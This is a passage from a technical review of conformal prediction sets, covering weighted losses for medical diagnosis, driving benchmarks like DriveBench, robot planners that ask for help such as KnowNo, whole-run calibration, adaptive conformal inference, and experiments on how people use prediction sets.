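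Such a low limit requires at least 399 calibration patients, about 20 of whom would have a collapsed lung. A separate threshold needs almost as many cases, 19, so weighting does not solve a shortage of cases. With only 399 patients, the sets would also have to include every diagnosis in the calibration data, even the minor ones.

Weighting only the loss also doesn't change the order in which diagnoses enter the set; it just makes all the sets longer or shorter. To favour serious diseases, the developer has to put the weights into the score too, for example by ranking diagnoses by $w(y)\,p(y \mid x)$. Suppose a model gives "normal" a probability of 0.70, "old scar" 0.26 and "early tumour" 0.04, with weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 1. The tumour ranks last by probability but first by weighted score, with 0.040 compared with 0.013 for the scar and 0.007 for "normal".

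The weighted loss still does not penalise extra entries. If missing a tumour is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up scan, listing a tumour with probability $p$ is worthwhile when $50p > 1-p$, which means when $p$ is above about 2%. If that probability is 4%, a hospital would do 24 unnecessary scans for each tumour it finds. This calculation depends on accurate probabilities near 2%, which are difficult to check because so few of those patients have the disease.

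A developer could instead combine both costs into one loss and control its average. But this loss can rise as the sets grow, because larger sets lead to more follow-up scans, so the developer would need the hypothesis tests from *Learn then Test* rather than conformal risk control.

None of these methods determines the weights. Annotators in the study by Kim and colleagues often disagreed about how serious an error was, even with written definitions of six risk levels, from no risk to catastrophic. Two hospitals that use the same model and the same calibration scans could therefore choose different weights and give the same patient different lists.

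## Evidence from driving and robotics

A car or robot has to pick one action, often within a fraction of a second, whereas a radiologist can study a list of possible diagnoses before choosing a treatment. The action also affects what the machine's cameras record next. Prediction sets can still help if the machine slows down or asks a person when a set contains several actions, but the coverage guarantee then has to hold over a whole series of decisions.

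*The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) lists three uses for vision-language models in driving: answering questions about the scene, explaining decisions and supporting high-level planning. In robotics, vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Other systems try to predict what a person working beside the robot is about to do. *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) warns that a robot that commits to such a prediction too early can behave unsafely. The experiments below all used recorded road scenes, simulated robots or robots in controlled trials, so they don't measure how often vehicles or robots in commercial service make mistakes.

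### Driving questions with damaged or missing images

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) introduced DriveBench, a benchmark with 19,200 images and 20,498 question-answer pairs. They tested 12 models on clean images, images with one of 15 kinds of corruption (such as fog, water on the lens or lost frames), and completely black images. The questions covered how other road users were moving (perception), where they would go next (prediction), what the car should do (planning) and how the car would steer and change speed (behaviour).

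GPT-3.5 graded the answers and their explanations out of 100. GPT-4o's planning answers scored 75.8 with clean images, 75.4 with damaged ones and 73.2 with black ones. Advice like "maintain a safe distance" suits almost any road, so it can earn points without an image. Damaged images lowered people's score on behaviour questions from 69.5 to 54.1, but lowered GPT-4o's only from 45.4 to 44.3.

Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions leaves out the credit for explanations. Random guessing would get about 33% on perception and 25% on behaviour.

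| | Perception, clean image | Perception, black image | Behaviour, clean image | Behaviour, black image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 93.3% | not tested | 69.5% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% | 25.5% | 24.0% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% | 36.5% | 40.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% | 33.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% | 23.0% | 36.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% | 26.5% | 30.0% |

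GPT-4o's accuracy on perception questions did not fall when the image was replaced with a black one. Xie and colleagues point out that these questions name a camera and give the object's position in its image, which lets a model guess how the object is moving. GPT-4o already scored at chance on behaviour questions with clean images, so a black image could not be expected to lower its accuracy.

Qwen2-VL-72B and Phi-3 fell below chance on perception when given black images, probably because they often declined to choose an option. Declining is sensible when there is nothing to see, but it scores the same as a wrong answer, so a large drop in accuracy without images can be a good sign.

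DriveLM, the dataset DriveBench draws on, was also strongly biased. The answer to 78.6% of its questions about the car's future movement was "going straight". At a risk level of 0.25, prediction sets containing only "going straight" would have met the 75% coverage target and missed every turn. Xie and colleagues resampled the questions to balance the answers.

Some models could recognise the damage but did not use that information in their driving answers. LLaVA-1.5-7B identified the type of bad weather about 70% of the time when asked, yet LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" whatever the image showed. When the question mentioned the damage, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points, and some models replied that they couldn't tell how an object was moving.

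Prediction sets can also look robust when the model ignores the image, because adding fog to the image changes neither the nonconformity scores nor the coverage on the same questions.

Newer models in *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of region-specific driving questions, depended more on the image. Gemma3-12B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B lost 11 to 17 points without the image, but only 1 to 4 when it was blurred. The older LLaVA-1.6-7B changed by no more than about two points in either case. The paper infers that the three newer models use the coarse layout of a scene and rarely its fine detail, although some of the questions may not need fine detail. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes USB, a benchmark that applies 20 kinds of disturbance to unstructured driving situations and grades both the reasoning and the decision.

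### Equal accuracy, different errors

Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, asked six open models yes-or-no questions such as "Should the driver turn on the headlights?" PaliGemma and SmolVLM were both 66.7% accurate on the bad-weather questions. PaliGemma was right on 68% of the questions where the answer was yes and 66% where it was no. For SmolVLM, the figures were 44% and 86%. If "yes" means there is a hazard, SmolVLM's errors are mostly missed hazards, and a single coverage figure could hide this, as overall accuracy does. Separate thresholds for "yes" and "no" would protect coverage for both answers, as separate thresholds did in Vovk's spam filter.

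All six models did better at night than on clear days. Moondream scored 80.2% at night and 36.6% on clear days. Gangisetty and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour cautious answers, which are usually right at night. A developer therefore can't assume that the scenes people find hardest have the lowest coverage.

Gangisetty and colleagues also added artificial fog, rain and snow to clear photographs. The models changed their answers in only 13% to 39% of cases, which the researchers interpret as weak use of the image. But many answers should stay the same, since weather doesn't change, for example, whether a traffic light is red. Without knowing the share of questions whose right answer changed, we can't tell whether the models changed their answers too rarely. An image generator added the snow, and it may have altered other parts of the scene.

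Negation caused clearer failures. Five of the models scored between 37% and 52% on negated bad-weather questions, where guessing would score about 50%, while Qwen2.5-VL scored 73%. A threshold calibrated on questions about what a driver should do may therefore give poor coverage on questions about what a driver should not do.

### Robots that ask when several actions remain

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built KnowNo, a planner that turns each choice of action into a multiple-choice question. Suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. KnowNo works as follows:

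1. A language model receives a text description of the scene and proposes four possible actions. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability, and the prediction set keeps those above a calibrated threshold, as with the score $1-p$.
3. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

The fifth option means the right answer is always on the list, even if the model did not generate it. This avoids the lower limit on the miss rate that applies to sampled answers, but the person then has to supply the missing action.

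Ren and colleagues calibrated their system, KnowNo, on 400 examples and wanted to be 99% sure that the threshold would reach its target. For a target of 85%, this means calibrating at a risk level of about 11% instead of 15%. They tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food over several steps and on a mobile robot that handled objects in an office kitchen. They compared it with "Simple Set", which adds options from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a chosen level, which they had tuned in simulation to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans.

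| Test and target | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Robot asked for help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, every trial |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | never |

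In the kitchen tests, KnowNo chose the right plan often enough to meet its target but completed only 76% of tasks, because the robot sometimes failed to carry out the plan, for example by dropping an object. The guarantee doesn't cover such failures. The success rates also depend heavily on human help. With GPT-3.5 as the planner and no physical robot, the system still met the 85% planning target, but it asked for help in 86% of cases.

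The robot still acts on confident hallucinations. If the model gives the metal bowl a probability of 0.97, the robot puts it in the microwave without asking. If the set contains several actions and all are wrong, the person can stop the robot. Both cases count as failures under the guarantee, although only the first damages the microwave. The guarantee assumes that the helper answers correctly and that the text describes the scene accurately, so it does not cover errors by the object detector.

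Later systems use images in the calibrated step. *Seeing with Partial Certainty* (2025) uses a vision-language model to match pictures of rooms to a user's descriptions and forms a prediction set of descriptions for each picture. This is still a single decision, but a robot moving through a building makes many.

### From one decision to a whole run

Suppose a robot makes 20 decisions in a run, and each prediction set contains the right action with probability 95%. If misses are independent, the chance that all 20 sets contain the right action is

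$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

Misses are rarely independent, and the answer then depends on how they cluster. If they all occur in the same 5% of runs, the other 95% are fully covered. If every run has exactly one miss, at a step that varies from run to run, coverage is still 95% at each step but no run is fully covered. Without an assumption about dependence, one can only add up the miss rates:

$$P(\text{at least one miss}) \leq 20 \times 0.05 = 1,$$

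which promises nothing. To guarantee 95% for the run with this bound, the miss rate per step has to be $0.05/20 = 0.0025$, so each step needs 99.75% coverage. A finite threshold at that level requires at least 399 calibration cases. These could be single steps drawn at random from 399 separate runs of the same length.

Calibrating on whole runs requires far fewer examples. KnowNo gives each calibration run the score of its worst step. If the right actions in a three-step run have probabilities of 0.90, 0.40 and 0.80, the run's score is $1-0.40 = 0.60$. The developer then picks the threshold from the sorted run scores as usual. A new run's worst score is at or below the threshold exactly when every step's score is, so the robot can apply the same threshold at each step without knowing the later steps. At a risk level of 5%, 19 runs are enough for a finite threshold, though its true coverage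 could easily be several percentage points below the 95% target. *CoFineLLM* (2025), which fine-tunes language models for robot planning, also calibrates on whole missions.

Treating individual steps or video frames as the calibration cases would break exchangeability. A camera that takes ten frames a second records nearly the same scene in consecutive frames, and a model that mistakes a wet road for a dry one will probably do so again in the next frame. Shuffling the frames would scatter these errors, so the shuffled sequence has a different joint distribution from the original. Because errors repeat within a drive, a thousand frames from ten drives contain much less information than a thousand frames from a thousand drives. If a developer randomly splits frames from the same drive between calibration and test data, nearly identical frames end up in both sets, and coverage on new drives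 could be worse than coverage on the test data.

A robot's actions affect what it sees next. After a wrong turn, it sees a corridor that it would never have entered on the right route, and calibration data from correct routes contain no such views. KnowNo's proof avoids this problem. Its calibration runs follow the correct actions, and a new run does too as long as the prediction sets contain them, because the robot either carries out the one correct action or asks a person, who picks it. The robot can leave the route only after a set omits the correct action, and that run already counts as a failure.

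### Whole-run calibration with images

*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) tested whole-run calibration on navigation models that follow written instructions through photographed buildings. At each step, the model sees a panorama and chooses a neighbouring viewpoint or stops. These are older, specialised models rather than general vision-language models.

ENCP (episode-normalized conformal prediction) divides each action's nonconformity score by $2-p_{\max}$, where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the model's most probable action, and then takes the highest score in each run. The division makes the threshold more lenient when $p_{\max}$ is low. It hardly helps with confident errors, since the divisor is only 1.03 when $p_{\max}$ is 0.97.

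The table compares ENCP with pooling all steps as if they were separate cases, at a risk level of 0.1, using the score $1-p$. R2R and REVERIE are sets of navigation instructions.

| Model and test | Pooled steps: steps covered, actions per set | ENCP: steps covered, actions per set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DUET, R2R | 85.4%, 2.6 | 96.5%, 6.7 |
| HAMT, R2R | 88.3%, 2.4 | 94.3%, 3.8 |
| DUET, REVERIE | 87.1%, 5.3 | 97.5%, 8.8 |
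| HAMT, REVERIE | 92.9%, 4.3 | 99.0%, 5.3 |

A change of buildings probably explains much of the low coverage of pooled steps. The calibration runs took place in buildings that the models had seen in training, and the test runs in new ones. Feliren and colleagues instead blame the dependence between pooled steps, but with many calibration runs, dependence mainly makes coverage more variable. They also say that pooled steps fell short in every case, but HAMT on REVERIE met its target at all three risk levels tested.

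The percentages in the table are for single steps, whereas ENCP's theorem guarantees that every step is covered in 90% of runs. When Feliren and colleagues drew calibration and test runs from the same pool, whole-run coverage averaged within 0.2 points of the target. In new buildings, it fell below the target in five of the six combinations of model and test. ENCP's single-step coverage stayed above 90% there because its threshold is set to cover whole runs, which is a much stricter target.

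The researchers also simulated a helper who always knows the right action. Without help, DUET completed 71.2% of R2R runs. When it asked for help whenever a prediction set had more than 15 actions, it asked at 6.4% of steps and completed 76.9% of runs. With a limit of eight actions, it asked at 32.3% of steps and completed 91.1% of runs. When it asked whenever more than one action remained, as KnowNo does, it asked at 68.7% of steps and completed 98.8% of runs.

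However, ENCP's guarantee doesn't cover these assisted runs, because its calibration runs follow the model's own choices, including wrong turns, and help sends the robot along a different route. Feliren and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that they compared the size limits on the test runs, so a limit chosen from these results might do worse in other buildings.

### Calibrating the robot together with its helper

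Calibration can include feedback if it runs the complete system, including the helper. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) does this with R2-VLA, a simulated robot arm that receives images from three cameras. A small network estimates how far the robot's next movement is from what an expert would do. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the expert takes over for that decision. The method doesn't use a prediction set, because a movement isn't a choice from a short list.

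To choose the threshold, the developer runs the calibration tasks from start to finish at each candidate value and counts the failures. Each value needs its own runs because one extra request for help can change the rest of the task. The developer then uses a hypothesis test, as in *Learn then Test*, to find the thresholds that keep the failure rate below the limit, and picks the one with the fewest requests.

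R2-VLA met its target success rate in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task group, but the targets were only 35% to 80%. With the model π0-FAST, average success rose from 62.8% to 72.0%, and the expert, which is another trained model, made 49% of the decisions. Handing over the same share of decisions at random gave 65.5%, so the estimates helped identify when to hand over. On the longest tasks, success was only 42.7% even though the expert made two thirds of the decisions. If handing over every decision is the best the system can do, no threshold can guarantee a failure rate below the expert's own.

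R2-VLA also saves the expert's corrections as examples for later runs. These examples change how the robot behaves, so Liu and colleagues recalibrate on fresh runs after each update and split the allowed chance of a false guarantee across the updates.

### Adjusting the threshold during use

A developer can't collect calibration runs for every kind of weather in advance. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, instead adjust the risk level after each decision. Let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the set at time $t$ missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. The working risk level $\alpha_t$ follows the rule

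$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target miss rate and $\gamma$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss.

The guarantee needs no assumption about the data. If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the set includes every option, so the next answer can't be a miss and the level rises again. If it goes above one, the set is empty and the next answer must be a miss. The level therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates over $T$ decisions gives

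$$\alpha_{T+1} - \alpha_1 = \gamma\,(T\alpha - \text{number of misses}),$$

and since the left side is bounded, the average miss rate can't stay far from $\alpha$:

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \leq \frac{\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\} + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the right side is $181/T$, which allows a deviation of 18 percentage points after 1,000 decisions and 1.8 points after 10,000.

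This guarantee applies to the long-run average, and *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the usual one. All the misses could fall in one storm. If the working level is 0.1 when the storm begins, the system can miss 23 times in a row before the sets include every option. A long stretch of easy driving can lengthen the streak, because hits raise the level and shrink the sets. Starting from 0.5, the system could miss 112 times in a row, which is about 11 seconds at ten decisions a second. A larger step size would shorten the streak but make the sets fluctuate more in ordinary conditions.

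Gibbs and Candès also prove that if conditions change slowly and satisfy some further assumptions, the miss rate at a single time is close to the target on average. Their experiments used share prices and election results. Ordinary calibration lost coverage during the 2008 financial crisis and whenever the vote count moved to a new time zone. The adaptive method kept coverage near 90% in both experiments.

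In those applications, the right answer is available before the next update or soon enough to use. If a car predicts where another vehicle will be in one second, it can check the prediction one second later. But if a model predicts that a pedestrian is about to step into the road and the car brakes, it may never be known whether the pedestrian would have stepped out. In that case, the update rule has no value for $\text{err}_t$.

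## Studies of people who are shown prediction sets

KnowNo, the robot planner that asks for help, keeps its guarantee only if the person picks the right action whenever the set contains it, and people don't always do so. A prediction set is useful only if people answer better with it than with a single answer or no help. The coverage theorem doesn't address whether they do, but several randomized experiments have tested this, all with paid volunteers recruited online.

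### Conformal sets against a fixed list of three

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, gave each of 450 people one of three tasks. The tasks were naming everyday objects photographed from awkward angles and shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, and saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people got no help, 50 saw the model's three most probable answers, and 50 saw a conformal set calibrated to the same coverage as the list of three. Everyone could choose any of the task's possible answers.

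| Task | Options | Model's top answer right | Average answers per set | Coverage of the sets | Choices from within the set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects | 20 | 83.3% | 1.68 | 94.1% | 95% |
| Emotions | 10 | 67.2% | 2.49 | 91.8% | 92% |
| Names | 20 | 91.1% | 1.82 | 98.2% | 99% |

People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with the list of three on every task, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations of individual scores. On the emotion task, people with conformal sets averaged 59.1% and people with the list of three averaged 55.4%. The sets improved scores by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations compared with no help, while the list of three gave no clear benefit on the object task. The sets did not consistently save time.

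Cresswell and colleagues attribute the advantage to the sets being shorter on average and to readers being able to judge uncertainty from their varying length. In a follow-up with less efficient emotion sets, which averaged 2.77 answers, accuracy fell to 56.9%. The drop is small enough to be due to chance, but it fits the pattern that people do best when the set has one answer.

The model alone was more accurate than people using its prediction sets on two of the three tasks, emotions and names. Its top answer was right for 67.2% of the emotions, eight percentage points more than people achieved with the sets. People with the sets were more accurate than the model only on objects.

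### Ordinary and corrupted photographs

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) set a harder task, with 1,000 possible labels. They assigned each of 600 people to one of four displays: no prediction, the model's top answer with its probability, its top ten answers with their probabilities, or a conformal set with a 95% target. Each person labelled four ordinary photographs and 12 that software had severely corrupted with blur, snow or frost. The calibration set contained only ordinary photographs.

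The table shows the share of correct labels. Images are "hard" if the model gave the correct label a low probability. The figures for hard images are estimates from a statistical model of the responses.

| Images | No help | Top answer | Ten answers | Conformal set | Model alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, all | 53% | 74% | 76% | 73% | 73% |
| Corrupted, all | 38% | 59% | 59% | 63% | 52% |
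| Corrupted, hard, about 30 labels per set | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% | 0% |
| Corrupted, hard, about 91 labels per set | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% | 10% |

On ordinary photographs, prediction sets were no better overall than a single top answer. Sets averaging eight labels did help on the hard ordinary photographs, where people were 74% accurate with sets and 56% accurate with the top answer. When the sets averaged about 51 labels, accuracy with them fell to 53%. On corrupted images that were still easy for the model, the top answer was always right, and people were more accurate with it (90%) than with sets (80%).

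The prediction sets had their largest advantage over the top answer where that answer was nearly always wrong. However, people shown sets of about 91 labels were no more accurate than those who had no help.

The choice of images probably favoured the sets. The sets contained the right label for 95% of the corrupted images in the test, but for only about 80% on average across all the images with these five corruptions. Even with 95% coverage, people labelled just 63% of the corrupted images correctly, so at least 32% of their answers were wrong when the right label was in the set. A robot's list of three or four actions is much easier to read than 91 labels, but KnowNo's assumption about its helper is still strong.

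People also overvalued the displays. Those with sets said they would pay $1.78 on average to have them for another 16 images, although they had earned only about $0.98 more with the sets than with no help. People overvalued the other displays by similar amounts.

### Do people treat a set of one as certain?

Relying on a set with one answer is usually sensible. Among the ordinary photographs that Zhang and colleagues held out, sets with at most one label had 96.1% coverage. But there were 13,967 of these sets, so about 545 missed the right label, and some of those would have contained a single wrong label, like the set that contained only "peaches". Neither trial reports how often people accepted the answer when it was wrong and the only one in the set. The nearest evidence comes from the people who saw only the model's top answer.

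People shown the top answer did not treat it as certain. On the easy corrupted images, where the top answer was always right, they still entered a different label about one time in ten. But wrong answers did mislead them. In the third row of the table, where the top answer was wrong for every image, their accuracy was 17%, compared with 24% for people without help. In the fourth row, where it was wrong for nine images out of ten, the figures were 41% and 52%. People shown a wrong answer therefore seem to have missed about a fifth to a quarter of the images they would have labeled correctly alone. The smaller of the two differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

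This display also showed the model's probability, and a low probability may have warned people that the answer could be wrong. A conformal set with only one answer usually comes with a statement like "95% coverage" instead, so people might be more likely to trust the answer when it is wrong.

In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people doing the emotion task were told on screen "There is a 92% probability" that the answer was among those listed. The 92% was an average over all comments, but a reader would naturally apply it to the comment on the screen. People chose from the set 92% of the time, and the researchers suggest that varying set sizes may help people see when to trust a set. The match between the two percentages is weak evidence for this, because people who rejected 8% of sets at random would produce the same match. If 8% of sets lack the right answer, those people would correctly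 reject a set on only about 0.6% of comments.

Participants saw the right answer after each response, in both practice and test trials, so they could learn how much to trust prediction sets that contained only one answer. A radiologist, by contrast, might wait weeks for a biopsy result or never see it.

Understanding coverage doesn't tell a reader how to use a prediction set. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best use of a set is underdefined. Suppose a reader sees {peaches, apples} and knows that such sets are right 90% of the time. The probability might be 85% for peaches and 5% for apples, or 45% for each. The set doesn't show which, so the reader has to judge from the picture.

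### Systems that only accept answers from the set

Requiring people to choose from a prediction set spares them from deciding when to trust it. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) compared this strict system with a lenient one that added the option "Other" for labels outside the set. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people about 1,200 images in 16 categories. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the classifier.

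The strict system, which makes people choose from the prediction set, gave higher accuracy than the lenient one, which lets them choose other answers, across the range of risk levels at which the systems performed well. The lenient system lets people answer correctly when the set omits the right answer, which the strict system makes impossible, but it also lets them leave a set that contains the right answer. Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 95 of 100 images, and people forced to choose from them pick it 88 times. If the same people could leave the set, they might wrongly do so on two of those 88 images. To break even, they would then have to get two of the five images whose sets omit the right answer, and those five are probably hard.

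A strict system also changes how the developer picks the risk level. Shorter sets make the choice easier but omit the right answer more often, so Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez look for the threshold at which people are most accurate. They assume that anyone who picks the right answer from a long set would also pick it from a shorter set that still contains it. This lets them learn about many thresholds from each response. With 120 calibration images there are 120 possible thresholds, and they can learn something about all of them from about seven responses.

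For confident hallucinations, though, the strict system is the worst case. If the set is {peaches}, a person who can plainly see apples has to answer "peaches". Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, define counterfactual harm as a case where someone would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. Under the same assumption about shorter sets, the rate of harm is

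$$P(\text{the person is right alone and the set omits the right answer}).$$

A developer can estimate the rate of harm from people's unaided answers before anyone uses the system, then limit it with conformal risk control. If the sets omit the right answer for ten of 100 images, and people alone would have got five of those ten right, the rate of harm is 5%.

No experiment can verify the assumption, because it concerns what the same person would have done with a different set. An experiment can check a weaker version, that people are more accurate on average with shorter sets that contain the right answer. But that version gives only a range for harm, which is 5% to 24% in the example. The upper limit also counts the 19 images that people get wrong alone but whose sets contain the right answer. Straitouri and colleagues found a trade-off between accuracy and harm, so the system with the highest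 average accuracy may also lead more people who would have been right alone to answer wrongly.

### Equal coverage and unequal help

Average accuracy can also hide differences between groups. In the first trial by Cresswell and colleagues, prediction sets tended to make people worse at recognizing objects that the model often got wrong, such as bandages and batteries. Using a separate threshold for each group would equalize coverage, and many researchers regard equal coverage as the standard of fairness for prediction sets.

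Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether equal coverage across groups leads to equal benefit. They recruited 600 people to judge occupations from photographs, occupations from short biographies, or emotions from voice recordings. The people in the photographs were grouped by age, and those in the biographies and recordings by gender. Participants got no help or one of three kinds of prediction set, all targeting 90% coverage: conformal sets with one threshold, conformal sets with a threshold for each group, or sets from a non-conformal method that fixes the average set size.

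The study measures benefit by how much the sets multiply the odds of a right answer. For example, if people are right 60% of the time without the sets, multiplying their odds by 1.37 raises their accuracy to 67%. The last column of the table divides the multiplier for the group that benefited most by the multiplier for the group that benefited least, so 1 means equal benefit.

| Task | Kind of set | Largest gap in coverage | Largest gap in answers per set | Inequality of benefit |
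| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs | One threshold | 11.4 points | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| | Threshold per group | 2.6 points | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| | Fixed average length | 5.8 points | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Biographies | One threshold | 2.7 points | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| | Threshold per group | 0.0 points | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| | Fixed average length | 3.3 points | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| Voices | One threshold | 3.9 points | 0.07 | 1.01 |
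| | Threshold per group | 0.6 points | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| | Fixed average length | 2.8 points | 0.12 | 1.02 |

Equalizing coverage made the benefit more unequal on all three tasks. The proposed explanation is that separate thresholds lengthen the sets for the harder group and shorten them for the easier one, and people do better with short sets, so the easier group gains more. With separate thresholds, the sets multiplied the odds by 1.37 for photographs of younger people and by 0.91 for photographs of older people, though the apparent harm to the older group was not statistically significant.

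The biography results don't fit this explanation well. Sets of fixed average length were almost equally long for men and women, yet the benefit was as unequal as with separate thresholds. Random variation alone also pushes the inequality measure above 1, because the measure compares the most and least helped groups. If separate thresholds had no effect on inequality, it would still increase on all three tasks by chance about one time in eight.

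Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing set sizes instead of coverage. That may be reasonable when coverage differs by a few points and people are free to choose outside the set. It would be a poor remedy for the night photographs with 33% coverage in the earlier example. Short sets would usually omit the right answer, and a system that accepts only answers from the set would then force people to be wrong. A developer could also equalize set sizes by adding wrong options to the easier group's sets, without helping anyone. Measuring people's accuracy in each group removes the need to use coverage or set size as a substitute.

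### Clinicians and models that answer in text

A limited search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that tested clinicians with conformal sets or showed people prediction sets from a vision-language model that answers in text, though such studies may exist. Cresswell and colleagues used CLIP, which doesn't generate text, to build their sets for objects and photographs.

Straitouri and colleagues cite a dermatology study by Jain and others in which physicians and nurses used a Google tool that suggests several possible skin conditions. The tool improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases. This supports giving clinicians a list of possibilities, but doesn't show whether calibrating the list's length improves diagnoses further.

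Recent medical work mostly evaluates prediction sets without showing them to people. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark for retinal disease screening, reports that calibration brought coverage close to the target even for a model whose uncalibrated sets almost never contained the right answer. It also warns that this result does not establish clinical utility. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), which evaluates models for cancer analysis, measures a "rescue rate", which is how often the set contains the right answer when the model's top answer is wrong.

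A high rescue rate does not ensure that prediction sets help the people who see them. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the rescue rate was about 90% for both groups of hard corrupted images. Compared with no help, the sets raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points in one group and lowered it by one point in the other.

The volunteers in these experiments all chose among short labels, and none had to judge a fluent explanation of a wrong answer or act within a fraction of a second. To test how radiologists react to prediction sets that contain only one answer, researchers would have to show them some sets that are wrong, withhold the correct diagnosis afterwards, and count how often the radiologists overrule the set.
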